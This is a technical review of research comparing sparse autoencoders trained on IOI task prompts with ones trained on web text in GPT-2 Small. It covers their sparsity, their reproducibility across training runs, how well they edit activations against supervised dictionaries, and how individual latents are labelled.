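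At $k$ = 3, TopK uses as many vectors per prompt as the supervised dictionary, so the two can be compared fairly on editing activations, and TopK came close to the supervised dictionary. Good performance at $k$ = 3 is also some evidence that three variables nearly suffice, because the dictionary can't spread each attribute over several latents and still reconstruct the activation, as it could at $k$ = 24.

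But $k$ = 3 doesn't determine which three directions a dictionary learns. Separate latents and S-Pos pairs reconstruct the idealised activations equally well, so without an L1 penalty there's no reason to prefer either. Real activations may carry some information about the template, place or object. If they do, merging S with Pos frees one of the three slots for that information, which reduces the error. So although TopK removes the L1 penalty, which favoured conjunction latents, reconstruction error may still favour them.

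Three active latents are also not expected everywhere in the circuit, since many locations hold S and Pos but not IO, and the name movers' outputs mainly hold IO. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in toy models whose true features are known, when L0 matches the true number of active features, autoencoders learn the features exactly. In a model where the true number was 11, a dictionary with an L0 of 18 had some mixed latents but still many correct ones, while an L0 of 5 mixed components of correlated features into every latent. Features that tend to exclude one another also get mixed, with negative signs, and every name in a template excludes the others from its slot. If these results carry over to IOI, setting $k$ too low is a greater danger than setting it too high, and $k$ could be too low if the three labels miss something that varies. The sweep had no value below 3, so it can't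 show whether two latents would be enough for the locations with two attributes.

### The web-text dictionaries

For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained dictionaries on OpenWebText at the same components of the circuit. These took more compute to train, so they trained fewer, all with the plain L1 variant. They started with an L1 penalty of 0.006 and retrained with another value where L0 or the reconstruction looked bad, such as 0.025 for the name movers' outputs.

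| | Task dictionaries | Web-text dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training activations | 20,000, many passes | 250 million |
| Latents | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Variants | L1, gated, TopK | L1 |
| Settings | full sweep at each location | one penalty, changed where results were poor |
| Evaluation data | 8,000 IOI prompts | 81,920 OpenWebText activations |
| L0 (L1 variant) | mostly below 25 | mostly 2 to 12 |
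| Recovered (L1 variant) | mostly above 0.8 of the logit difference | mostly 0.4 to 0.9 of the language-model loss |

The difference in width is smaller than it looks because between 20% and 90% of the web-text latents were dead, depending on the location. Dead latents here include any that were active less than once per million activations. That leaves about 800 to 6,600 working latents to cover all of OpenWebText.

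A gated or TopK task dictionary therefore differs from these in variant and amount of tuning as well as training text, and any of the three could contribute when it beats one of them. The second round produced up to 168 candidates for each location (12 settings at 14 checkpoints), and Makelov and colleagues took more care this time to choose ones suited to controlling the model. Comparing only L1 dictionaries removes the difference in variant but not the difference in tuning.

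### Why the training scores can't be compared

Each kind of dictionary was scored on its own kind of text, so the last two rows of the table are not evidence that the task dictionaries need more latents but preserve more of the model's behaviour.

A web-text dictionary's decoder bias is fitted to web text rather than to what IOI prompts have in common. On an IOI prompt, the dictionary may need latents for grammar or for the word "to" in addition to latents for the names. Its L0 on OpenWebText therefore gives little indication of how many latents it would need on IOI prompts.

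The recovered scores also measure different quantities. The IOI score uses the gap between two particular names, while the OpenWebText score uses the model's ordinary prediction loss, which depends on the probability of the correct next token at every position. A dictionary could therefore keep a head's signal about the repeated name while losing most of what the head contributes to web text, or the reverse. Makelov and colleagues saw signs of this. Web-text dictionaries with fewer active latents generally did better on their IOI tests, even when they recovered less of the loss on OpenWebText.

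A proper comparison has to put both kinds of dictionary through the same test on the same prompts, as their editing experiments do.

### Two thousand passes over the same prompts

A task dictionary trains on 20,000 distinct examples for 2,000 epochs, or 40 million examples in total. A web-text dictionary trains on 250 million distinct examples, about six times that total. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million web-text activations for one to three passes. Extra passes can't add information about names and roles and only let the autoencoder fit the same vectors more closely, so memorisation is a reasonable worry.

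The dictionary can't memorise the training data by giving each prompt its own latent, because there are about 20 prompts for every latent. But the number of distinct kinds of activation matters more. Where a head's activations encode only S and Pos, there are just 432 kinds, few enough for each to have its own latent. In that case, memorising the training data is nearly the same as learning S-Pos conjunctions.

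*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) offers a rough analogy from image models. It describes a ReLU autoencoder trained to remove noise from photographs of faces. The autoencoder stored the photographs in its weights when it was trained on only five, but captured general statistics of the data when it was trained on 10,000. The IOI dictionaries have plenty of prompts but, at some locations, few distinct kinds, and it's not obvious which case they resemble more.

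Testing on held-out prompts would detect some memorisation, depending on what is held out. A dictionary with one latent for each training name has no latent for a new name, so recovering 80% of the logit difference on the template and words that Makelov and colleagues set aside for testing would be good evidence against pure memorisation. But at least one of their experiments seems to have used the same names in training and testing. In a large sweep on the queries of one name mover, they count about 93,000 combinations of IO, S and Pos, which requires all 216 names. They also find latents for up to 85% of the IO names, which could hardly happen if they had trained on only half of the names. Scores from this sweep probably measure how well a dictionary works on new sentences with familiar names.

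The same sweep is the best evidence on whether more data would help. It went up to 100,000 prompts, 8,192 latents and 6,000 epochs. The dictionaries still found many IO names and few S names, so a shortage of prompts is unlikely to be the cause of this imbalance.

Makelov and colleagues also checked directly whether overfitting explained why name order oddly split into ten or more latents. They found that the order latents were more similar across random seeds and across training sets than chance, and concluded that overfitting was not the only cause. This test is fairly weak, because a result above chance could still leave many latents without a close counterpart. Among 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector already has a cosine similarity of about 0.4.

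### Would another run find the same latents?

Training starts from random weights, so two dictionaries trained on the same data can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on a layer of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were with a much larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. Many of the latents that weren't shared were easy to interpret, so an interpretable latent may not appear again in another training run.

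Narrower dictionaries and smaller values of $k$ gave more overlap in these experiments, which is encouraging for a task dictionary with 1,024 latents and $k$ = 3. Longer training also increased overlap, but it used more text, whereas longer training in the IOI procedure means more passes over the same prompts. L1 dictionaries overlapped with each other more than TopK ones did, even at equal sparsity. If that holds on IOI prompts, the variant that does best at editing may be the least reproducible of the three.

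The amount of data matters a lot for reproducibility, and much less for performance. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million-token version even with the smaller amounts. The latents were another matter. Using the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose, they obtained these figures for two kinds of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B:

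| Training tokens | Latents shared with the 500M version, L1 | Same, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

(BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each token.) A task dictionary that recovers most of the logit difference could therefore consist largely of latents that another run wouldn't find. The exact numbers don't apply to a task dictionary, because web text contains far more to learn than two templates, and Ghosh and colleagues used each activation only once.

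They also prove that a dictionary trained on a random subset of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the data grow, provided that the optimal dictionary is unique and training finds it. The proof assumes that both dictionaries are trained on activations from the same distribution. This isn't true of a task dictionary and a web-text dictionary, so their latents need not converge even with more data.

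In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on data and on $k$. They trained three TopK autoencoders at each setting on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if the other two autoencoders both contained a close match. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k$ = 64, but only 3% at $k$ = 256.

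Latents that change from run to run can still capture something reproducible as a group. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again with general text. The latents that almost never reappeared contributed little to the reconstruction and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. But together they spanned much the same subspace in every run, though each run divided it up differently. Something similar could happen with name order in the IOI dictionaries. Separate runs might all capture the difference between ABB and BAB but split it among different groups of prompts. The direction would then be reproducible even though the individual latents were not.

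## Whether IOI-trained latents can control the model's answer

A dictionary can be used for control if exchanging a few latents changes the model's answer as intended, even if every training run produces different latents. Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by editing the activations to change only one attribute of an IOI prompt, such as the indirect object from Mary to Mike. The best task dictionaries performed nearly as well as a dictionary computed from labels, while the web-text dictionaries did badly. However, the task and web-text dictionaries differed in more than their training text.

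### A yardstick computed from labels

Nobody knows exactly which directions GPT-2 Small uses for the names, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's latents against the true directions. Makelov and colleagues instead compare the latents with the supervised dictionary, whose vectors are averages over labelled prompts minus the overall average. They computed these averages from 20,000 prompts, separately for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit, and checked them on another 5,000.

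The supervised dictionary's reconstructions are sums of a few directions, like an autoencoder's, so the same tests apply to both. If the supervised vectors, with their fixed strengths, can control the model's answer and the latents can't, then a sum of a few directions is enough to control the answer, and the latents fail for another reason.

The test is biased, though, because its edits change IO, S or Pos, the same attributes that have their own supervised vectors. An autoencoder that divides the activations differently, but just as sensibly, starts at a disadvantage. Makelov and colleagues call this a central limitation and reduce it by letting the experimenter exchange any latents, whether or not they are interpretable.

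There is also some evidence that the supervised vectors reflect what the heads compute. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on the dot product of a query and a key. If both are sums of supervised vectors, the product splits into one term for each pair:

$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_i \sum_j q_i \cdot k_j$$

For one name mover, head 0 in layer 10, nearly all of these terms were close to zero. The S vectors in the query interacted with the S vectors in the key, and the Pos vectors did the same, as the known circuit predicts. The IO vectors also interacted, but with a negative sign, so this head attends less to both names because of their identity and can tell them apart only by their order. Averages unrelated to the head's computation would be unlikely to produce such a sparse pattern, and other ways of computing the dictionary gave a less sparse one.

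### Sufficiency and necessity

The first two tests evaluate reconstruction as a whole. Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of groups of heads at once, such as the outputs of all the name movers and their backups, because a single head often has little effect.

Sufficiency is the share of the normal logit difference that remains when the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ replaces the activation $a$:

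$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{SAE}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

Necessity measures the effect of taking the reconstruction away. The experimenter replaces $a$ with $\mu + (a - \hat{a})$, which keeps only the average activation and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the logit difference is then $\Delta_{\text{err}}$, the score is

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{err}} - \Delta_{\text{mean}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{mean}}|}$$

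A perfect reconstruction leaves no error, so this intervention is the same as mean ablation and the score is 1. A useless dictionary that always outputs $\mu$ leaves the activation unchanged and scores 0.

Suppose the normal logit difference is 3.3 and mean ablation lowers it to 2.3. If the reconstruction gives 3.1 and its removal gives 2.5, sufficiency is 0.94 and necessity is 0.8. The useless dictionary would still have a sufficiency of 0.70 here, because the rest of the model produces most of the logit difference. A middling sufficiency score can therefore mean very little where ablation has a mild effect, and necessity is more informative.

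The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. According to the published paper, L1 task dictionaries also did well, while L1 web-text dictionaries did not. In the May 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues were less positive about the L1 task dictionaries, describing their reconstructions as significantly worse than the supervised dictionary's, though not catastrophically bad.

Neither test can show that a dictionary separates the attributes, because a dictionary with one latent for each full combination of names and order would pass both.

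### Changing Mary to Mike with two latents

The supervised edit replaces $\text{io}_{\text{Mary}}$ with $\text{io}_{\text{Mike}}$. With an autoencoder, the experimenter first has to choose which latents to exchange. Makelov and colleagues did it like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and on a target prompt with Mike in place of Mary. Save the activations $a$ and $a'$ of each head in the group.
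2. Encode both with the autoencoder, which gives latent activations $f_i$ for the original and $f'_i$ for the target.
3. Choose a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to add, with at most $k$ latents in total, so that the edited activation $a_{\text{edit}}$ is as close as possible to the target:

$$\min_{R,\,A}\; \Big\| a - \sum_{i \in R} f_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} f'_i u_i - a' \Big\|_2$$

4. Patch the edited activations into the model and compare its top next token with the one it gives when $a'$ itself is patched in.

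Finding the best sets in step 3 is computationally hard in general, so they used a greedy search, which picks one latent at a time.

For example, suppose a name mover's output has three active latents, one for Mary with an activation of 6 and two others with activations of 2 and 1. On the target prompt, Mary's latent is inactive, a latent for Mike is active at 5, and the other two are unchanged. If all four latents are at right angles, the original and the target differ by $6u_{\text{Mary}} - 5u_{\text{Mike}}$, which has a squared length of 36 + 25 = 61. Removing Mary's latent reduces this to 25, while adding Mike's would only reduce it to 36, so the search removes Mary's first. Adding Mike's then brings the distance to zero. This edit has $k = 2$, the smallest value that can exchange one name for another.

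Edit accuracy is the share of edits that give the same top token as the full patch:

$$\text{edit accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(a_{\text{edit}}^{(n)}) = \text{answer}(a'^{(n)})\big]$$

An edit is therefore judged by whether its effect matches the patch's, and the right answer is not always the new name. For example, changing the order of the names in the S-inhibition heads' outputs should lower the attention to Mary's position instead of John's, so a successful edit makes the model more likely to answer "John".

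Edit magnitude measures how much of the reconstruction the experimenter had to remove. Each active latent has a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{f_i\, u_i \cdot (\hat{a} - b_{\text{dec}})}{\|\hat{a} - b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2}$$

and the weights of all the active latents add up to 1. The magnitude is the sum of the weights in $R$. In the example, Mary's latent has a weight of 36/41, or about 0.88. That would be alarming if the supervised edit removed only a third of its reconstruction, but not in a name mover's output, which mostly consists of the indirect object anyway. A magnitude of 1 means that the edit has overwritten the whole reconstruction.

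The procedure gives the autoencoder a large advantage because the experimenter already has the target activation and can choose different latents for every prompt, whereas the supervised edit always uses the same two vectors for Mary and Mike. Success shows that a few latents carry most of the difference between two prompts, but not that they reliably control the name.

### Results by variant

The table covers edits of IO and Pos on IOI prompts. It omits edits of S because, as Makelov and colleagues explain in the preprint, they are uninformative: the model's unedited answer usually already agrees with the full patch. The value in the last column of the first row also comes from the preprint. The number of latents includes both removals and additions.

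| Dictionary | Training text | Latents changed | Edit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | labelled IOI prompts | 2 | above 80% at every location |
| TopK, $k$ = 3 active | IOI prompts | 2 | close to supervised |
| Gated | IOI prompts | 2 | close to supervised, usually behind TopK |
| L1 | IOI prompts | 2 to 6 | markedly worse |
| L1 with fixed random directions | IOI prompts | 2 to 6 | much worse than ordinary L1 |
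| L1 | OpenWebText | 4 to 32 | often little effect with fewer than 32 |

The gated and TopK results come from a systematic search by Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. For the L1 and gated variants, Makelov chose the penalty that brought the edited activations closest to the target ones. TopK involved no such selection, since $k$ was fixed at 3, and it still did better than gated dictionaries on most edits, so selection is unlikely to explain its lead. Gated edits also removed a larger part of the reconstruction than supervised edits.

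Shrinkage is probably part of the reason L1 dictionaries edit poorly even though they reconstruct well. In the idealised activation of length 8, the latent for Mary should be active at about 4.6, but at λ = 5.0 it reaches only about 2.1. Exchanging it for the latent for Mike removes 2.1 of Mary, leaving 2.5, and adds 2.1 of Mike, so the edited activation still contains more Mary than Mike. A lower λ reduces shrinkage but makes more latents active, so one exchange may cover only part of a name. Gated and TopK dictionaries largely avoid this trade-off, which would explain why they do better.

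Makelov and colleagues found that L1 dictionaries improved only marginally when more latents were changed, which suggests that fragmentation is not the whole problem. They did not test the effect of shrinkage separately.

Sparsity turned out to be a better guide to a good edit than reconstruction. For each location, the search compared 56 dictionaries (four penalties at 14 checkpoints) by L0, by recovered logit difference and by the distance between edited and target activations. A lower L0 went with closer edits. A higher recovered logit difference did too, but less strongly and less regularly. Part of this is built into the test, because an edit that may change only two latents covers less of the reconstruction when 25 are active than when three are. Still, someone who picks a task dictionary mainly for its recovered logit difference could easily end up with one that is bad for control.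 (The comparison used distance as a stand-in for edit accuracy, so it's indirect evidence.)

### Choosing latents by their interpretation

In a second version of the test, Makelov and colleagues chose the latents by F1 score instead of by distance. To change Mary to Mike with $k = 2$, they removed the active latent with the highest F1 for IO = Mary and added the latent with the highest F1 for IO = Mike. Edits with Gated and TopK dictionaries worked less well this way but still had a clear effect. The difference was small for the L1 variant, whose edits were already poor with distance-based selection.

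So some of the control comes from latents that don't match the label best. This fits with how F1 works: it ignores how strongly a latent is active, so the latent that best detects Mary need not contribute the most to the part of the activation that represents her. The result may also reflect real differences between the two dictionaries. In the L1 and gated dictionaries chosen for editing, the latents closest to the supervised IO vectors had substantial cosine similarity to them, but the match was weaker for Pos. The gated latents worked better than the L1 latents, even though they were somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors.

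Another experiment on the name movers' outputs put no limit on the number of latents. Makelov and colleagues took every latent with an F1 above a threshold from the target prompt and kept the others from the original. (They don't specify whether the dictionaries were trained on IOI prompts or web text.) With a threshold of 0.6, the model mostly predicted the new name. With 0.7 or 0.8, it did so much less often. But even at 0.8, keeping only the latents above the threshold and replacing all the others preserved the original answer. This may be because the rest of the model is still processing a sentence about Mary, which reinforces the latents for Mary but has to be outweighed by the latents for Mike.

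### Random directions and web-text directions

An edit could in principle succeed because of the editing procedure, even if the learned directions contributed nothing. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained only the encoder and biases of some L1 task dictionaries, keeping the decoder directions fixed at their random initial values. These dictionaries therefore reconstructed the activations from a sparse set of random vectors.

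Dictionaries with random directions edited much worse than ordinary L1 task dictionaries, so the learned directions matter. This is expected because even the closest random direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to a given name vector, can remove only about 16% of that vector's squared length. The control only covers the L1 variant, so it doesn't show how much TopK's success depends on its directions, but random directions would presumably do even worse with three active latents.

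More surprisingly, Makelov and colleagues report in the preprint that the random-direction task dictionaries performed on par with the web-text dictionaries. This shows how little control the web-text dictionaries gave. It does not show that directions learned from web text are no better than random ones, because the random-direction dictionaries still had an encoder and a bias fitted to IOI prompts.

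Web-text dictionaries often needed 32 or more changed latents before the edit had a clear effect, and then the removed weight sometimes approached 1. At some locations even 32 changes failed. If their L0 on IOI prompts is as low as on OpenWebText, the two prompts together have at most about 24 active latents, and an edit of 32 can replace all of them. The edited activation is then

$$a_{\text{edit}} = \hat{a}' + (a - \hat{a})$$

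which is the target's reconstruction plus the original's reconstruction error. If the model's answer still doesn't change as it should, the dictionary must have missed a good part of the attribute, so that Mary is still in the error term or Mike is not in the reconstruction. This agrees with the poor sufficiency and necessity scores. For these web-text dictionaries, the problem is at least partly that the task information is missing, and not only that it is spread over many latents.

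### Years, animals and sports

Makelov and colleagues also ran the editing test on the greater-than task, which uses prompts about years. They trained L1 task dictionaries with λ = 5.0 on the outputs of seven heads in GPT-2 Small, and edited the starting year. Changing two latents gave the same outcome as the full patch 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no intervention. The scoring has only two outcomes, and the patch itself changed the outcome in the other 62% of cases.

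This result is much better than the same variant's result on IOI, but the test is easier. The only attribute to edit is the year, which has 20 possible values, and a dictionary with one latent per year would pass without separating anything. Makelov and colleagues report how often the edits matched the patch but not how much of the reconstruction they removed. They did not try a web-text dictionary here, so this result can't be used to compare the two kinds of dictionary.

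A third task does test dictionaries trained on general text. It uses a small model, with four layers and 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ends with a phrase like "So Tom really loved both". Either the animal or the sport is a reasonable next word. Makelov and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts from 25 names, six animals and nine sports. They scored the animal as correct if its logit was the highest among the six animals, and likewise for the sport.

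The unedited model got the animal right 75.9% of the time and the sport 85.5% of the time. When the last layer's activation at "both" was patched in from a prompt with a different animal, the model gave the new animal 77.1% of the time, and its accuracy on the sport stayed almost the same. Editing the animal with supervised vectors gave 73% accuracy on the new animal and 82.8% on the unchanged sport, so these vectors again captured most of the effect of patching.

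The TopK autoencoders were trained on TinyStories, with 8,192 or 16,384 latents and $k$ = 32 or 64. They reconstructed the activations well, but changing two, four, six or eight latents was not enough to match the supervised edits. Good reconstruction and a strong autoencoder variant therefore don't guarantee control when the dictionary comes from general text.

A stronger conclusion is hard to draw, because the test was also stricter. If the eight changes are four removals and four additions, they replace an eighth of the 32 active latents, while a single exchange in the IOI dictionaries with $k$ = 3 replaces a third. Makelov and colleagues also did not train a dictionary on the "both" prompts, and such a dictionary might have failed too.

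### Web-text dictionaries in other models

An earlier experiment looks more favourable to web text. When Cunningham and colleagues edited Pythia-410M's activations on IOI sentences, latents trained on the Pile needed fewer and smaller changes than principal components to produce the same effect. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions and its predictions for the other sentence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They chose which latents to change first by ranking them by average effect over 50 IOI examples.

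This result is compatible with the failure of the web-text dictionaries in GPT-2 Small, because the two tests used very different standards. Principal components are a much weaker baseline than supervised vectors. KL divergence also reflects partial progress, whereas edit accuracy counts only edits that make the top token correct. This test was stricter in one respect, since the same ranking had to be used for all prompts. Dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty could not bring the predictions as close to the target, however many latents were changed, because their reconstructions left out more of the activation.

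Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, extended the evaluation against supervised dictionaries to other models. While Makelov and colleagues relied on a circuit that others had already mapped by hand, Venhoff and colleagues found the relevant connections between heads automatically, using gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one. They then computed supervised dictionaries from 10,000 prompts and compared them with publicly available autoencoders trained on general text.

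On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. The public autoencoders, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did worse on both tests. Changing even 16 latents to edit the subject or the order of the names had no significant effect on the answer. The larger autoencoder was somewhat better at editing the indirect object.

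The second task was induction, in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Venhoff and colleagues tested it with names on GPT-2 Small, the smaller Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. In all three, supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 for reconstruction and succeeded in more than 80% of edits. The autoencoders again did worse, though they had some success on Gemma-2-2B. For one group of connections, edits that changed 16 latents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit. With two changes, the autoencoder with 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases and the one with 16,000 in about 5%.

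So the weakness of web-text dictionaries isn't limited to the ones that Makelov and colleagues trained. But in *SAGE*, Venhoff and colleagues applied the public autoencoders, which were trained on the residual stream, to the outputs of single attention heads. They took the latents active in the residual stream, kept those whose directions were similar to the head's output, and fitted new strengths by least squares. This avoids training an autoencoder for every head, but an autoencoder designed for one kind of activation may do worse on another for reasons unrelated to its training text.

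### How much of the difference is due to the training text

Makelov and colleagues suggest that task dictionaries do better because IOI prompts match the IOI task better than web text does. The best support for this comes from comparing L1 dictionaries at the same heads. Changing six or fewer latents in the task dictionaries could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, while the web-text dictionaries often required changing 32.

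Even there, the autoencoders differed in tuning and width as well as in training text. Makelov and colleagues selected each task dictionary by its performance on IOI prompts, so it benefited from IOI data in both training and selection. In *SAGE* the larger public autoencoders mostly did better, so width seems to affect editing, although nobody tuned width for this purpose in either study.

The IOI results show how much tuning can matter. In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues concluded that both task and web-text dictionaries fell short of the supervised dictionary. After a second round of training, still on IOI prompts, the task dictionaries were competitive with it. The web-text dictionaries never got a second round. If the task dictionaries hadn't either, the natural conclusion would have been that both kinds of autoencoder are poor tools for control.

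In the "both" task and *SAGE*, several other dictionaries trained on general text also did worse than supervised edits, which makes it less likely that tuning alone would close the gap. This evidence is inconclusive because neither includes a task dictionary. Task data probably help on the task's own prompts, but how much is quite uncertain.

To isolate the effect of the text, an experimenter would train both kinds of dictionary at the same heads, with the same variant, width and number of activations. They would choose the settings for both on one set of IOI prompts, test them on another, and compare edit accuracy at equal edit magnitude. A third dictionary, trained on web text but only on activations at the word "to", would also be useful. The task dictionaries for the later heads were trained only on activations at that token, so some of their advantage could come from the fixed token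 rather than the IOI sentence.

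## What single latents respond to in IOI-trained dictionaries

In the editing tests, the experimenter swaps whichever latents bring an activation closest to its target, so a dictionary can pass without anyone knowing what its latents respond to. Makelov and colleagues also labelled the latents one at a time. Many respond to a recognisable property of the prompt, such as a particular name being the indirect object. In one name mover head, however, the L1 task dictionaries had hardly any latents for the subject's name, and the order of the names was spread across ten or more latents with no obvious meaning.

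### How a latent gets its label

By F1 score, the best description of a latent is always the exact list of prompts on which it is active, which is useless. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider only descriptions that make sense to a person. For activations at the second "John" and at the final "to", the main candidates are:

- the order of the names
- a particular name as IO or as S, with or without its position in the sentence
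- a particular name in either role, again with or without its position
- the usual gender of the subject's name, as classified by GPT-4

The keys and values of the name movers need different labels. (A head compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies the values of the tokens it attends to.) These keys and values come from the first two names, before either name recurs, so they can't yet indicate which one is the indirect object. Their labels use only the current name, its position and its gender.

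A latent may also respond to several names, so the procedure ranks the single-name labels by F1 and combines the best two, the best three and so on, up to ten names for task dictionaries and 30 for web-text dictionaries. Suppose a latent is active exactly when the indirect object is Mary, Alice, Ruth or Emma, and all names are equally common. The label "IO = Mary" has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.40. Combining two of the names raises F1 to 0.67, three to 0.86 and all four to 1. Adding a fifth name lowers it to 0.89, so the latent gets the four-name label.

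Makelov and colleagues justify building labels this way by arguing that if IO, S and Pos are enough for a good supervised dictionary, any latent that matters for the task should correspond to some set of combinations of their values. Intersections and unions of the values are the simplest such sets, but a latent may not match a simple one.

A label only shows a correlation, so they also tested whether the well-labelled latents carry the information needed for the task. In the task dictionaries, they measured the logit difference after subtracting every active latent with an F1 below a threshold, and again after subtracting those at or above it instead. With a threshold of 0.6, keeping the well-labelled latents often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. The test somewhat favours the well-labelled latents, because subtracting the poorly labelled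 ones leaves the dictionary's reconstruction error in the activation, and that error may contain some of the task information.

### Which labels occur at which heads

The labels mostly agree with the circuit Wang and colleagues mapped. In the table, L5H9 means head 9 in layer 5, with layers and heads counted from zero.

| Location | What the labelled latents respond to |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads in layer 0, outputs | almost only the subject's name |
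| Duplicate-token head in layer 3, output | the subject's name, and position |
| Induction heads L5H5 and L5H8, outputs | the indirect object coming first |
| Induction head L6H9, output | which name comes second |
| Induction head L5H9, output | a mixture, including positions of names regardless of role |
| S-inhibition heads | mainly names in the subject role, and gender at L7H3 |
| Name movers, queries | apparently only the order of the names |
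| Name movers, keys | position, and names combined with position |
| Name movers, values | the current name |
| Name movers, outputs | the indirect object's name |

The keys and values suggest how the position signal works. The query contains the subject's position, and the keys contain matching position information, so the head can attend away from the subject without using the subject's name. The head then copies a value, which contains the name.

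Most of this inventory seems to describe dictionaries trained on web text, but Makelov and colleagues report that the interpretable latents in task dictionaries were qualitatively similar. This is surprising because the web-text dictionaries did so badly in the editing tests. A dictionary can evidently contain latents that detect the right properties and still reconstruct too little of the activation to control the answer.

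The similarity is also loose, because it concerns the kinds of labels rather than the latents' directions, and because the web-text latents could match a union of 30 names while the task latents could match only ten. Only some web-text latents are active on IOI prompts, and the number with a good label ranged from 25 to 1,176 depending on the location. A dictionary with separate latents for IO, S and Pos would need just 434, so many of the 1,176 must be conjunction latents, latents for sets of names, or near duplicates.

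The entry for the name movers' queries also conflicts with a result for L10H0, a name mover whose queries hold the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the order. Task dictionaries trained on those queries had many latents for IO names. If the table's entry comes from web-text dictionaries, the narrow data may have helped here, because the task dictionary learned information that the head holds.

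### Latents for small sets of names

One latent in the output of L9H9, another name mover, is active for 23 indirect objects, with an F1 of 0.86. Since labels for task dictionaries stop at ten names, it presumably belongs to a web-text dictionary. Makelov and colleagues describe it as a latent for names that begin with "E", and they found similar behaviour on web text. But only 12 of the 23 names begin with "E", including Elijah, Emily and Eva. The others include Andrew, Leo, Paige and Keith, and all 23 except Aaron contain the letter "e". The latent may have more to do with spelling in general than with first letters. Another latent at this head is active only for Ashley, with an F1 of 0.95.

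A high F1 for a label with many names shows that the latent depends on who is named. Such a label could not fit every latent, even though there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten names out of 216. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would have a recall of about 0.05 for every name, and joining names would not raise that. But a high F1 doesn't show why those names belong together, or whether GPT-2 Small treats them as a group.

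A count of names with matching latents can include names that share a latent. A latent active for exactly three names has an F1 of 0.5 for each, so at a threshold of 0.5 a single latent can match up to three names.

### Missing subject names

The queries of L10H0 are a good place to look for several kinds of latents. The S-inhibition heads supply the subject's name and the order, and the two name movers in layer 9 supply the indirect object's name. Removing either name from the queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

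Makelov and colleagues ran their large sweep of L1 task dictionaries on these queries, with up to 100,000 prompts. They counted a name as found if some latent had an F1 of at least 0.5 for it. This standard is loose, since either precision or recall can be as low as a third if the other is perfect.

| L1 penalty | IO names found, 1,024 latents | IO names found, 8,192 latents | S names found, 1,024 latents | S names found, 8,192 latents |
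|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

No setting produced latents for more than 22 of the 216 S names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion, meaning that the dictionary has latents for one attribute but few for another that is also causally relevant.

Conjunction latents can't explain much of the shortage. A latent for "John is the subject and the order is ABB" has an F1 of 0.67 for S = John, so it would count. A latent shared by two or three subjects would also count. The dictionary could still represent subjects through latents for larger sets of names, which would score below 0.5. But the preprint reports that editing the subject in the name movers' queries also failed with L1 task dictionaries, even though Makelov and colleagues let the experimenter choose any latents.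 So information about the subject seems to be hard to use as well as hard to label.

Their explanation is the length of the vectors. In the supervised dictionary for these queries, the IO vectors are slightly longer on average than the S vectors. The L1 loss makes such a difference matter more than one would expect. If a vector of length $c$ has no latent, it adds $c^2$ to the squared error. If it has one at right angles to the others, the loss falls to $\lambda c - \lambda^2/4$. The latent therefore saves

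$$c^2 - \lambda c + \frac{\lambda^2}{4} = \Big(c - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2$$

If an IO vector has length 2.5 and an S vector has length 2, their latents lower the loss by 4 and 2.25 at λ = 1. At λ = 3, the reductions are 1 and 0.25, a fourfold difference for a vector that is only 25% longer. Both latents still lower the loss, and a dictionary with 8,192 latents has room for both. This calculation explains why training would favour the IO names, but not why it would leave out most of the S names.

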